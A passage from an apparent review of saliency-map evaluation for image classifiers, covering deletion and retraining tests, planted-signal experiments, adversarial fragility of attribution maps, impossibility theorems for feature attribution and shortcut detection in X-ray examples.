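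Removal tests are also harder to interpret when the class covers much of the image, because the remaining pixels may be enough for the prediction. In another of their examples, the "agricultural land" probability was still 0.98 after they removed the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest. It fell to 0.64 at 50% and 0.31 at 90%. The small initial drop doesn't show that the map was wrong, since the rest of a field looks much like the part removed.

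Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the substitute matters. They used a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with a fixed intensity: one far below any in the test scans ("black"), one far above ("white"), or the lowest in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch at all, so nothing has to take its place. The numbers are deletion areas:

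| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately. Gradient Attention Rollout scores best when patches are replaced with black, Grad-CAM scores best when they are replaced with the lowest intensity or with white, and the two tie when attention masking is used. HiResCAM does slightly worse than a random order with black patches but clearly better than one with attention masking.

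The changes at the top of the ranking are small, and the confidence intervals overlap. The gap between the best method and a random order is more informative. It grows from 0.009 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking. Black patches apparently disrupt the network so much that the order in which they are applied hardly matters.

The study didn't cover CNN fixations, DeepLIFT or Eigen-CAM, and its preferred solution is hard to apply to them. An ordinary CNN has no built-in way to ignore a patch, because its filters slide over every position.

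Klotz and colleagues, who were looking for better settings for image classifiers, checked the reliability of IROF by adding noise to the images or the weights. A reliable measure should barely change when the noise is small and leaves the prediction alone, but should change when the noise is large and alters the prediction. On images with many colour and infrared bands, replacing the most important segments with random values gave a reliability score of 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for black and 0.64 for the mean value. Using the mean value but removing the *least* important segments first gave 0.75.

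Removing the least important parts first leaves most of the evidence in place for longer, so if the map is faithful, the prediction should stay high until near the end. Klotz and colleagues recommend this order but advise caution with faithfulness measures in general.

Removal tests still have some value despite this objection, because a comparison uses the same substitute for every method. If a large gap between methods persists with several substitutes, and in both deletion and insertion, it is hard to dismiss as an artefact.

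### How much of the lead comes from knowing the class

Deletion and insertion usually track the probability of one class, which favours methods that use that class to compute their maps. Poolpol and colleagues estimated the size of this advantage by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. They used absolute gradients, so that evidence for and against a class wouldn't cancel.

With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475. A random order scored 0.512, so Grad-CAM lost about four-fifths of its lead over random order. Its insertion area fell from 0.637 to 0.528, compared with 0.505 for a random order. Last-layer attention, which does not depend on the class, had a deletion area of 0.407, which was better than the averaged Grad-CAM's.

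Part of Grad-CAM's lead over Eigen-CAM may have the same cause. That part is hard to estimate, because averaging and taking absolute values also change the map in other ways. HiResCAM's deletion area, for example, rose only from 0.417 to 0.421.

The original comparison may still be fair, because a map meant to explain a class decision should depend on the class. The averaged comparison has a narrower use, which is to find which class-independent map best shows the regions that matter to the network's output in general.

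### Retraining after removal

Remove and retrain, or ROAR, avoids testing a network on images unlike its training data. The researcher makes a map for every training and test image, replaces each image's top-scoring pixels, and trains a new network on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels must have held information that the remaining pixels didn't provide.

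Poolpol and colleagues report that Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR, found several attribution methods to be close to a random ranking. This is worrying, but unlike deletion, ROAR measures how much information about the class is left in the images, not what the original network used.

For the classifier that recognised boats by the water, a faithful map would highlight the water, and ROAR would remove it from every boat photograph. A network retrained on those images could learn to recognise hulls instead and remain accurate, so the faithful map would score poorly. A map that highlighted both the boat and the water would score better, even though the original classifier did not use the boat.

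The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If removing the highlighted pixels leaves a boat-shaped hole in every photograph of a boat, the new network can learn to associate that shape with the label "boat". ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since each method and each amount of removal requires its own round of training.

### Planted motifs in simulated DNA

Removal tests can rank maps, but they don't provide a correct map for comparison. Researchers can come closer to one by planting the evidence themselves. Rattenberry did this with watermarked X-rays to test Eigen-CAM, and Shrikumar and colleagues did it with artificial DNA to test DeepLIFT.

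The DeepLIFT paper describes a test on random sequences of 200 DNA letters. Some had motifs inserted, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. A small CNN learned three tasks: detecting the GATA1 motif, detecting the TAL1 motif, and detecting whether both were present.

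The researchers could then say in advance how a good method should score the motifs. TAL1 motifs should score high for the TAL1 task and low for the GATA1 task. For the "both" task, each motif should score high, and higher still when the other motif is also present.

In the "both" task, DeepLIFT with Rescale at every layer sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even though the sequence contained both motifs. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had the same problem. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected it.

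This failure resembles the earlier hull-and-sail example, and shows that the problem also occurs in a trained network.

Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input never missed TAL1 in this way, but it gave TAL1 positive scores in the task that concerned only GATA1. It would have scored as well as RevealCancel on a test that counted only misses.

When a sequence contained several TAL1 motifs, RevealCancel divided the credit among them, so a low score for one copy doesn't mean that the motif was unimportant. Credit could be divided in the same way among several boats in a photograph.

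An important limitation of the experiment is that the researchers knew what determined the labels, but not exactly what the network had learned. It might have relied on only part of a motif. Motifs can also appear by chance in the random background. CAGATG, a typical TAL1 match, should appear in about 4% of the background sequences at the letter frequencies used, and near matches are more common. The researchers pointed out a chance CAGTTG in one sequence. Gradient times input and guided backpropagation could give such weak matches too much weight.

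The experiment is a good reason to prefer RevealCancel to Rescale in the last layer of a network that has to combine two signals. It is weaker evidence about photographs, where patterns are larger and more varied and there is no obvious neutral reference.

### Image grids with disconnected parts

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele controlled the network's connections instead of its training data. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For each class, they measured the share of the map's positive scores that fell in the cell containing that class. A map with evenly spread positive scores would have 25% in that cell.

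In an ordinary grid test, the network processes all four photographs together. A dog in one corner can raise the score for the breed shown in the opposite corner, so a map that highlights both dogs may be correct.

Rao and colleagues' stricter test, called DiFull, rules this out. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own classifier head. The other three photographs can't affect a head's score, so any importance that a map for that head assigns to them must be wrong.

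Two opposite corners of the grid contain the same class, to reveal methods that highlight everything typical of a class, whether or not it was connected to the head. Grad-CAM, for example, applies one weight per channel to the whole grid, so if the class is "boat", it can highlight a second boat that had no connection to the score.

The researchers tested 11 methods on a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18, but these didn't include CNN fixations, DeepLIFT or Eigen-CAM. They found that some apparent differences between methods nearly vanished when all the methods explained the same layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than tracing a prediction back to the pixels, as DeepLIFT does. Neither Klotz nor Guo and colleagues corrected for this when they compared Grad-CAM with DeepLIFT.

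The rules of the three methods allow some predictions about DiFull, although no published experiment has confirmed them here. Eigen-CAM makes the same map for all four heads. If $L_i$ is the share of that map in cell $i$, then

$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Its average would be exactly 25%, the same as an even map, whatever the photographs and however well it outlined the objects.

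DeepLIFT and CNN fixations should both score 100% on DiFull, because they trace back only along the network's connections and so can't highlight a photograph that isn't connected to the head. But they would get the same score even if they highlighted the wrong part of the right photograph, so the score doesn't show whether "boat" depended on the sail or the water.

### What a deletion test of CNN fixations would need

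None of these experiments included CNN fixations. A deletion test would need a ranking of all 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph, but the method produces only unranked dots and leaves the other pixels blank. Blurring the dots with a Gaussian would provide a ranking, though the result would then depend partly on the width of the blur.

Another test would remove only the pixels under the dots and compare the drop with the drop from removing the same number of random pixels. This would avoid the blur but leave the photograph covered in specks, and a CNN may react to the specks themselves. Moving the whole pattern of dots to another part of the photograph would be a fairer control, because both altered images would have the same number of specks at the same spacing.

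## How the maps behave on slightly altered images

Removing pixels visibly damages a photograph, but researchers also test saliency maps with changes too faint for a person to notice. They check whether the predicted label and the map change. The result is hard to interpret when only one of them changes.

### A new label with the same map

An adversarial image has been altered slightly to make a network give a different answer. Both Mopuri et al. and Muhammad and Yeasin made such images with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. Each paper uses VGG-16 and shows two ImageNet photographs.

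In the CNN fixations paper by Mopuri and colleagues, adversarial noise changed the predicted labels and disturbed the maps from gradient-based methods, but the dots from CNN fixations still covered the objects. They concluded that CNN fixations is robust to such noise. Muhammad and Yeasin claim the same robustness for Eigen-CAM, whose maps were almost identical before and after the noise was added. But in their examples, the maps from CNN fixations and Grad-CAM changed.

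These results are in tension, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because dots can move and still land on the object. Neither paper measures how similar the maps are, so the evidence for each claim is a pair of photographs judged by eye.

A map that barely changes when the image is slightly altered is clearly useful for finding the object, which hasn't moved, but it is less useful for explaining the model's decision. If noise changes the label from "boat" to "dock" and the map covers the hull and sail both times, the map doesn't show what changed the decision. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would also produce nearly the same picture both times.

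The network may have relied on the sail both times. If the noise altered the sail's pixels so that they now support "dock", a faithful map would still highlight the sail. This is a reasonable defence of CNN fixations, because the method traces back from the new label and could have ended elsewhere in the image.

Tracing both labels on both versions of the photograph would test this. Changing only the label would show whether the dots depend on the label, and changing only the image would show how the noise affected the path. If all four maps were the same, the fact that the dots stayed in place would not be evidence that the sail supported "dock".

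The reply is a weaker defense of Eigen-CAM, whose map couldn't have changed in response to the new label. It's also unfair to count Grad-CAM's changed maps as a fault, since they may explain different labels, such as "boat" for the original image and "dock" for the altered one.

### Which layers the noise affects

Muhammad and Yeasin infer from the steady Eigen-CAM maps that adversarial noise mainly affects the fully connected layers, and say this explains why the other methods' maps changed. But those layers receive only the last feature maps, and their weights are fixed, so the noise could only have changed the label by changing those feature maps.

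Eigen-CAM can miss such a change because it plots only the strongest pattern. In the gull-and-sail example, the gull channel has two activations of 10 and the sail channel has one of 3. The "boat" score comes entirely from the sail activation. If "dock" has a fixed score of 2 and noise lowers the sail activation from 3 to 1, the prediction changes from "boat" to "dock". Eigen-CAM's map is (10, 10, 0, 0) both times, even though the noise acted entirely through the convolutional features.

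Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) also provide experimental evidence against the inference in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six blocks, then reset some blocks and retrained them on adversarial images while keeping the others frozen. Retraining the early blocks made the networks much more resistant to attack, but retraining only the late ones did not. In a ResNet-50, the features of adversarial and ordinary images already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth.

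This evidence isn't conclusive for DeepFool. Siddiqui and Breuel used a different attack, which limits how much each pixel can change instead of looking for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The middle blocks also mattered more on ImageNet than on smaller images. And the layers where retraining helps aren't necessarily the ones the noise affects most.

A proper test would measure the relative change in the activations $a_l$ at every layer $l$, over many DeepFool images:

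$$r_l = \frac{\lVert a_l(x+\delta) - a_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert a_l(x)\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the noise. Repeating the measurement with random noise of equal size would provide a comparison. The results would support Muhammad and Yeasin's argument if the two kinds of noise changed the convolutional layers about equally and differed in their effect only on the fully connected layers.

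A small change in the features can change the output a lot if it lies in a direction that the head weights heavily, so the size of the change isn't enough to judge its effect. In a network with a single linear layer after pooling, the difference between the dock and boat scores changes by exactly $(w_{\text{dock}} - w_{\text{boat}}) \cdot \Delta h$, where $w_{\text{dock}}$ and $w_{\text{boat}}$ are the head's weights for the two classes and $\Delta h$ is the change in the pooled features.

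### The same label with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to an image that alter its map but not its predicted label. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and SqueezeNet, a small CNN. They computed DeepLIFT maps using the Rescale rule, with a mean image as the reference, and scaled the absolute scores to add up to 1.

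For a map $I(x)$, they searched for noise that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

and keeps the predicted label. $D$ measures the difference between the two maps, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the scores in a chosen region. Each attack took 300 small steps and kept the image with the most altered map among those that still had the original label.

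The baseline test moved every pixel value up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. With $\epsilon = 8$ (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), the 1,000 top-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for DeepLIFT, plain gradients and integrated gradients. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but all three methods' maps had shifted to a cloud above it.

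The 30% figure is less bad than it sounds. A thousand pixels are about 2% of the image, so two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%, and the overlap measure counts a high score that moves to the next pixel as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps, though the truck example is harder to dismiss.

A small example, which is not from their paper, shows how a DeepLIFT map can jump. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, with $a = 5$ and a reference of zeros, and $b$ rises from 4.9 to 5.1:

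| $b$ | Output | Rescale scores for $a$, $b$ | RevealCancel scores for $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 5, −4.9 | 2.55, −2.45 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2.5, −2.5 |

The output hardly changes, but both Rescale scores disappear because the unit has switched off. The scores add up correctly in every case. RevealCancel is much steadier here because it also includes the effect $a$ would have had without $b$. Ghorbani and colleagues tested only Rescale, so their result may not apply equally to RevealCancel.

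They trace the fragility partly to the number of inputs. For a simple score $S = g(w^T x)$, noise $\delta$ changes each entry of the gradient by the relative amount

$$\frac{w^T\delta \; g''(w^T x)}{g'(w^T x)}$$

An attacker can set $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, so that the small changes to the pixels all increase $w^T\delta$. If the weights have a fixed overall length and are spread evenly over $d$ inputs, $w^T\delta$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many inputs as a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, so the same $\epsilon$ would have seven times the effect. The researchers did find that maps of CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb.

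### Whether the map or the network is fragile

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient map shows the network's sensitivity at one image, so the maps for the original and altered images can differ and both be right if the network itself behaves differently at each.

This defence is convincing for gradients but less so for what people usually want from a map. If the highlighted area moves to another part of a scan while the diagnosis and its confidence stay the same, the map is a poor guide to where a doctor should take a biopsy. The paper reports no test that covers first the truck and then the cloud in the altered photograph. If only covering the truck lowered the score, the map that highlighted the cloud would be hard to defend.

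*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that many stability tests count the network's weaknesses as faults of the attribution method. The network's output can differ considerably between two images that look alike and even get the same label. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the altered images when random noise of up to 0.05 was added to each pixel value, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06.

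They therefore count two images as similar only if the pixels are close and the logits for the predicted class, $F_y$, are too:

$$\lvert F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)\rvert \le \delta, \qquad \lVert \tilde x - x\rVert_2 \le \rho$$

Here $\delta$ and $\rho$ are chosen limits. Robustness is measured by the average distance between the maps of such images, which are produced by a generative network trained on each photograph.

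Comparing the logits is better than checking only the label. However, the generator loss printed in the paper becomes zero when the logit has fallen by $\delta$ or *more*, which pushes the images to the edge of the paper's own definition or beyond it. Equal logits also don't guarantee that the network relied on the same evidence. If a second sail has replaced the first as the main support for "boat", the logit could be the same, but a faithful map should still change.

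### Adding a constant to every image

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* avoids this difficulty with a change that provably makes no difference to the network's output. The researchers added the same image $m$ to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it:

$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" added a constant to every input image and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it, so the later activations and the gradient stayed the same. In the main experiment, this shifted the pixel values of handwritten digits from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Plain gradient maps didn't change, but gradient-times-input maps did. Integrated gradients changed with a reference of zeros and stayed the same with a black reference, because the value for black had shifted with the data.

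The experiment didn't include DeepLIFT, but its formula gives the same result. A reference of zeros means black in the original range and white in the shifted one. Switching the reference from black to white can move all the credit from one part of a boat to another, as in the hull-and-sail example. If the user also adds $m$ to the reference, every difference-from-reference stays the same, and so does the map.

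A flat black reference can't follow a shift that has a pattern of its own. The researchers first added a checkerboard, which then appeared in the maps. They also designed a shift to make a chosen picture $\hat s$ appear in the gradient-times-input map of one digit:

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

Multiplying the gradient by $x + m$ then gives exactly $\hat s$. When $\hat s$ was a drawing of a cat and the shift was limited to 0.3 to keep the digit visible, the cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either reference. DeepLIFT should have a similar weakness if its reference doesn't include the shift, because it also multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference.

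Images can be altered unintentionally because software often differs in how it scales and centres pixel values. Innani and colleagues warn that these choices affect DeepLIFT's results on pathology images. They recommend trying several reference inputs and comparing the maps with those from integrated gradients or from covering parts of the image.

Eigen-CAM passes this test automatically, because the shift does not reach the layer it plots. CNN fixations should pass too, because only its last step, from the first layer to the image, uses the shifted values, and that step can change the colour channel but not the marked pixel. Both predictions assume that the padding at the image borders includes the shift.

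### Recent measurements, and how much stability is worth

Arrighi and colleagues added faint random noise to images and measured the structural similarity of the maps before and after, where 1 means identical. They compared networks trained with the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, and with two contrastive losses:

| Images and training loss | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0.49 | 0.54 |
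| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, triplet | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet-S50, cross-entropy | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-S50, supervised contrastive | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet-S50, triplet | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Eigen-CAM was steadier in five of the six comparisons, but none of its scores justifies calling the maps "almost identical". Some of the change may come from the unresolved sign of the principal component.

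Eigen-CAM's score on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, depending on how the network was trained. The training loss may not be the only cause, because the two contrastive networks also made 500 passes through the training images instead of 200. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also compares how training strategies affect the sensitivity of several kinds of map, including DeepLIFT's. The strategy that produced the steadiest maps also lowered accuracy.

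Sengupta and colleagues measured how far DeepLIFT's scores drifted under noise, using data from brain recordings, movement sensors and electricity demand. The drift was between 0.994 and 0.998, but integrated gradients and a method that shuffles features had almost the same values, so the measure barely distinguishes the three methods. CNN fixations appears to have no stability measurements beyond the four DeepFool photographs.

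Even a good stability score would be weak evidence of a map's quality, because, as Sengupta and colleagues point out, an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. In their test, a simple model built on the features that such an explanation ranked highest had no predictive value, while one built on gradient-times-input scores explained 87% of the variation.

A saliency method can be stable at least partly because it ignores what the network learned. This seems to be true of one version of layer-wise relevance propagation in *Playing the Network Backward*. It had the lowest maximum sensitivity of the methods compared on a transformer, at 0.166, but it also kept the most of its original map after the researchers randomised the network's weights.

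## What a user can infer from a map about the network's behaviour

Suppose a doctor suspects that a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays relies partly on a hospital's watermark in the corner. She makes a saliency map of one X-ray. If the watermark is bright on the map, she concludes that the network relies on it, and if the watermark is dark, she concludes that the network doesn't.

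The doctor's rule is a diagnostic test of the network. Its sensitivity is the share of watermark-reliant networks that it catches, and its specificity is the share of other networks that it clears. Someone who ignored the map and answered "it relies on the watermark" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The two figures add up to 100% at any guessing rate, so her rule is useful only if its total is higher.

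### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attribution scores can fail to beat this kind of guessing. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, applied to any moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from one or more references, as in DeepLIFT's summation-to-delta condition. A method is linear if adding two networks' outputs together also adds their scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, write this as

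$$\phi(x, f + \lambda g) = \phi(x, f) + \lambda\,\phi(x, g)$$

where $\phi(x,f)$ is the list of scores for image $x$ and network $f$, and $\lambda$ is any number. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

A simplified version of the proof needs only one feature. Let $w$ be the brightness of the watermark, from 0 to 1, and suppose the network's pneumonia score is $g(w)$ plus a separate term for the rest of the X-ray. Integrated gradients and SHAP then give the watermark a score of $g(w) - g(w_0)$, where $w_0$ is its brightness in the reference. Say that a network relies on the watermark if a slight change in its brightness would change the pneumonia score. Here are four possible networks, for an X-ray with $w = 0.5$ and a reference with $w_0 = 0$:

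| Network | $g(0)$ | $g(0.5)$ | Effect of a slightly brighter watermark | Watermark's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | None | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | Raises the pneumonia score | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | None | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | Raises the pneumonia score | 0 |

A and C can behave identically for every watermark of about this brightness and differ only near the reference, yet the watermark scores 1 in A and 0 in C. The same is true of B and D. Changing $g$ far from the image can give the watermark any score, whatever the network does near the image.

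A doctor who sees a score of 1 could therefore have network A or network B. If she answers "relies" with probability $p$, she is right about B with probability $p$ and right about A with probability $1-p$, which again add up to 100%. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because the two maps are the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of their datasets and tested how well attribution scores could be used to answer questions about the networks. On images, the results were near chance, so the problem also occurs in networks that nobody designed to cause it.

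### How far this applies to DeepLIFT

Bilodeau and colleagues don't mention DeepLIFT, even in their appendix. DeepLIFT is complete, apart from the difficulty with max pooling, but whether it is linear depends on how the network is built.

If two networks run side by side and a final unit adds their outputs, DeepLIFT's scores for the combination are the sum of its scores for the parts. But the theorem defines linearity for functions, and DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, Rescale gave Sundararajan and colleagues' two equivalent networks, $f$ and $g$, scores of (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) at the input (3, 1). A network that computes $f - g$ always outputs zero, so a linear method must give both inputs a score of zero, but Rescale gives them −0.5 and 0.5.

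The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover DeepLIFT, but the simplified proof still works. One can build networks A to D from ReLUs, with a separate branch that receives only the watermark. All the change in that branch comes from $w$, so DeepLIFT must give the watermark a score of $g(w) - g(w_0)$ under either the Rescale or the RevealCancel rule. No method of interpreting DeepLIFT scores can beat guessing on all of these networks. We can't tell from this argument how often the problem occurs in an ordinary VGG-16.

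The scores are still meaningful. In network A, a slight change to the watermark has no effect, but the score of 1 correctly gives the effect of changing the watermark from its reference brightness to its actual brightness. The doctor makes a mistake if she uses that score to answer a different question, such as what a slight change would do.

A user who wants to know how much a watermark on an X-ray affects the network's output could run DeepLIFT with the same X-ray, minus the watermark, as the reference. Every other pixel would match the reference and score zero, so the scores of the watermark's pixels would add up to the exact difference in output between the two X-rays. But the user could get the same total without a map, by running the network on both X-rays and subtracting one output from the other.

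### Why the other two methods are no safer

Eigen-CAM and CNN fixations are neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But Eigen-CAM produces the same map whether the classifier head uses the watermark's channel or gives it a weight of zero, so for any rule that tries to tell these two cases apart from the map, sensitivity and specificity again add up to 100%. The theorem relies on networks constructed to behave in particular ways far from the image, whereas here changing one weight in the head is enough.

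CNN fixations can mislead a user about a network's behaviour because it discards how much each unit contributes. Two networks might be identical except that the weight from a watermark-detecting unit to "pneumonia" is 0.1 in one and 10 in the other. If both predict pneumonia, CNN fixations gives them the same dots, but removing the watermark might change only the second network's diagnosis.

### What extra assumptions can restore

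The theorem is a worst-case result showing that every rule fails on some networks, but the doctor has one particular network, which came from ordinary training. If ordinarily trained networks rarely behaved like A or D, a bright watermark could still be good evidence. The near-chance results on images count against that possibility, though they come from a small number of networks.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau attribute the result to very general assumptions about the model, and their own work shows what a stronger one can do. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give no credit to inputs the network ignores, and change their scores only slightly when the function changes slightly. For a smooth function $f$ of $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, their results imply

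$$\big\lVert \phi(x,f) - \nabla f(x)\odot(x - x')\big\rVert_2 \le \frac{L_x\, d}{2}\, M$$

Here $x'$ is the reference, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, $L_x$ limits how fast the scores can change as the function changes, and $M$ measures how sharply $f$ curves. If $f$ is linear, $M$ is zero and each score is exactly the gradient times the difference from the reference. The doctor could then work out the effect of any change to the watermark.

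This limit isn't much help with photographs. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, and with that many, even a little curvature can make the limit too loose. ReLU networks also have kinks, where the slope changes suddenly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau handle these by smoothing the network slightly, but $M$ grows without bound as the smoothing gets finer. They do cite earlier work in which DeepLIFT and similar methods behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks.

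Examining a network's behaviour over many images instead of one isn't enough by itself. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero on every real image even though the network depends on it.

A small example, which is not from their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays have both a watermark and a grain pattern from a portable scanner, and the other half have neither. The network's pneumonia scores are:

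| | No grain | Grain |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0 | 3 |
| Watermark | 2 | 1 |

SHAP averages the effect of adding the watermark before and after the grain, and fills in missing features from other X-rays in the collection. On an X-ray with both features, adding the watermark first raises the average score from 0.5 to 1.5, and adding it second lowers it from 2 to 1. Its SHAP value is therefore zero, even though erasing it from that X-ray would raise the pneumonia score from 1 to 3. The value is also zero on X-rays with neither feature, so a user who checked the whole collection would wrongly conclude that the watermark didn't matter.

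Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose computing SHAP values on shuffled data, in which each feature takes its values independently of the others. In this example, shuffling adds X-rays with only a watermark or only grain, and the watermark's SHAP value is 1 on both. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero on all the shuffled data, the feature has no effect anywhere on that data, and that a small average value limits the effect of discarding the feature. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the usual algorithm for approximating SHAP values.

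The proof does not cover DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP. The guarantee would also be awkward to apply to images, because shuffling every pixel independently produces pictures that look like noise, so it would cover a lot of network behaviour that a doctor will never see.

### What a bright region leaves open

Even if the watermark affects the score, the map doesn't show what about it matters. *Signal or noise?*, which tests attribution methods on recordings of the heart's electrical activity, gives the example of the T-wave, a bump that follows each beat. If a map highlights it, the network might be using its height, shape or timing. Likewise, the watermark could matter because of its letters or brightness, or just because something is in that corner. The maps in that study also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point, with an average correlation of 0.52.

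A bright region of a map also needn't contain any sign of disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the answer but still help a model by cancelling out noise. Suppose one patch of lung has a brightness of $d + b$, where $d$ is the effect of disease and $b$ is the exposure of the X-ray, and an empty corner has a brightness of $b$. A network can recover $d$ by subtracting the corner's brightness from the patch's. With a black reference, DeepLIFT gives the corner a score of $-b$.

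That map is faithful, because the network does use the corner. A doctor would still be wrong to take it as evidence of a shortcut, or of something medically interesting there.

### Whether people find a shortcut they weren't told about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already know about. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They then compared networks that had learned the shortcut with networks that hadn't.

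The researchers tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. These methods could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained the signal. They were worse at detecting the blur. Their maps could also make a network appear to rely on a signal when it didn't.

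The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. They warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. SmoothGrad maps didn't help participants detect the shortcut, even when they had been warned. The only explanation that helped was TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined. It helped only participants who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was a visible signal.

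Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the maps may contain the information even if people can't see it. For each planted signal, they used simple pictures of shapes to train 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained a separate classifier to tell from a single heatmap which group a network belonged to, and tested it on networks it hadn't seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

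| Planted signal | All images | Images of the affected class, without the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 79.9% | 83.7% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Faint noise | 71.7% | 85.7% |

The last column is the most surprising because the heatmaps revealed the shortcut even though the signal was absent from those images. Cardozo and colleagues also found a flaw in structural similarity, the measure Adebayo and colleagues had used to compare heatmaps, since an artificial set of perfect heatmaps scored 0.991 and a set of pure noise scored 0.996.

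This doesn't help the doctor, though. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 140 networks, each labelled as having the shortcut or not, while she has only one network and no such label. Training such a classifier also requires knowing which shortcut to plant, so the signal is unknown only in a limited sense.

A demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) produced a similar effect with a marker in one corner of the image. The network that had learned to use the marker was right on 98% of marked images and 63% of unmarked ones. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner on all the marked images and 92% of the unmarked ones. For plain gradients, the figures were 96% and 56%.

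A user who sees Grad-CAM highlight an empty corner in image after image has good reason to investigate. DeepLIFT would not highlight that corner if its reference were a clean image of the same scene, because the corner would match the reference and score zero.

Real shortcuts may be harder to spot than a marker that stays in the same place in every image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that they often change position between images, may be rare, and may not show up on every map even when the network uses them consistently. Its method combines saliency maps with outlines of image parts to summarise which parts matter across many images. In tests on two datasets, this revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images, which a user looking at a single map would probably miss.

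### Whether maps help people judge a prediction

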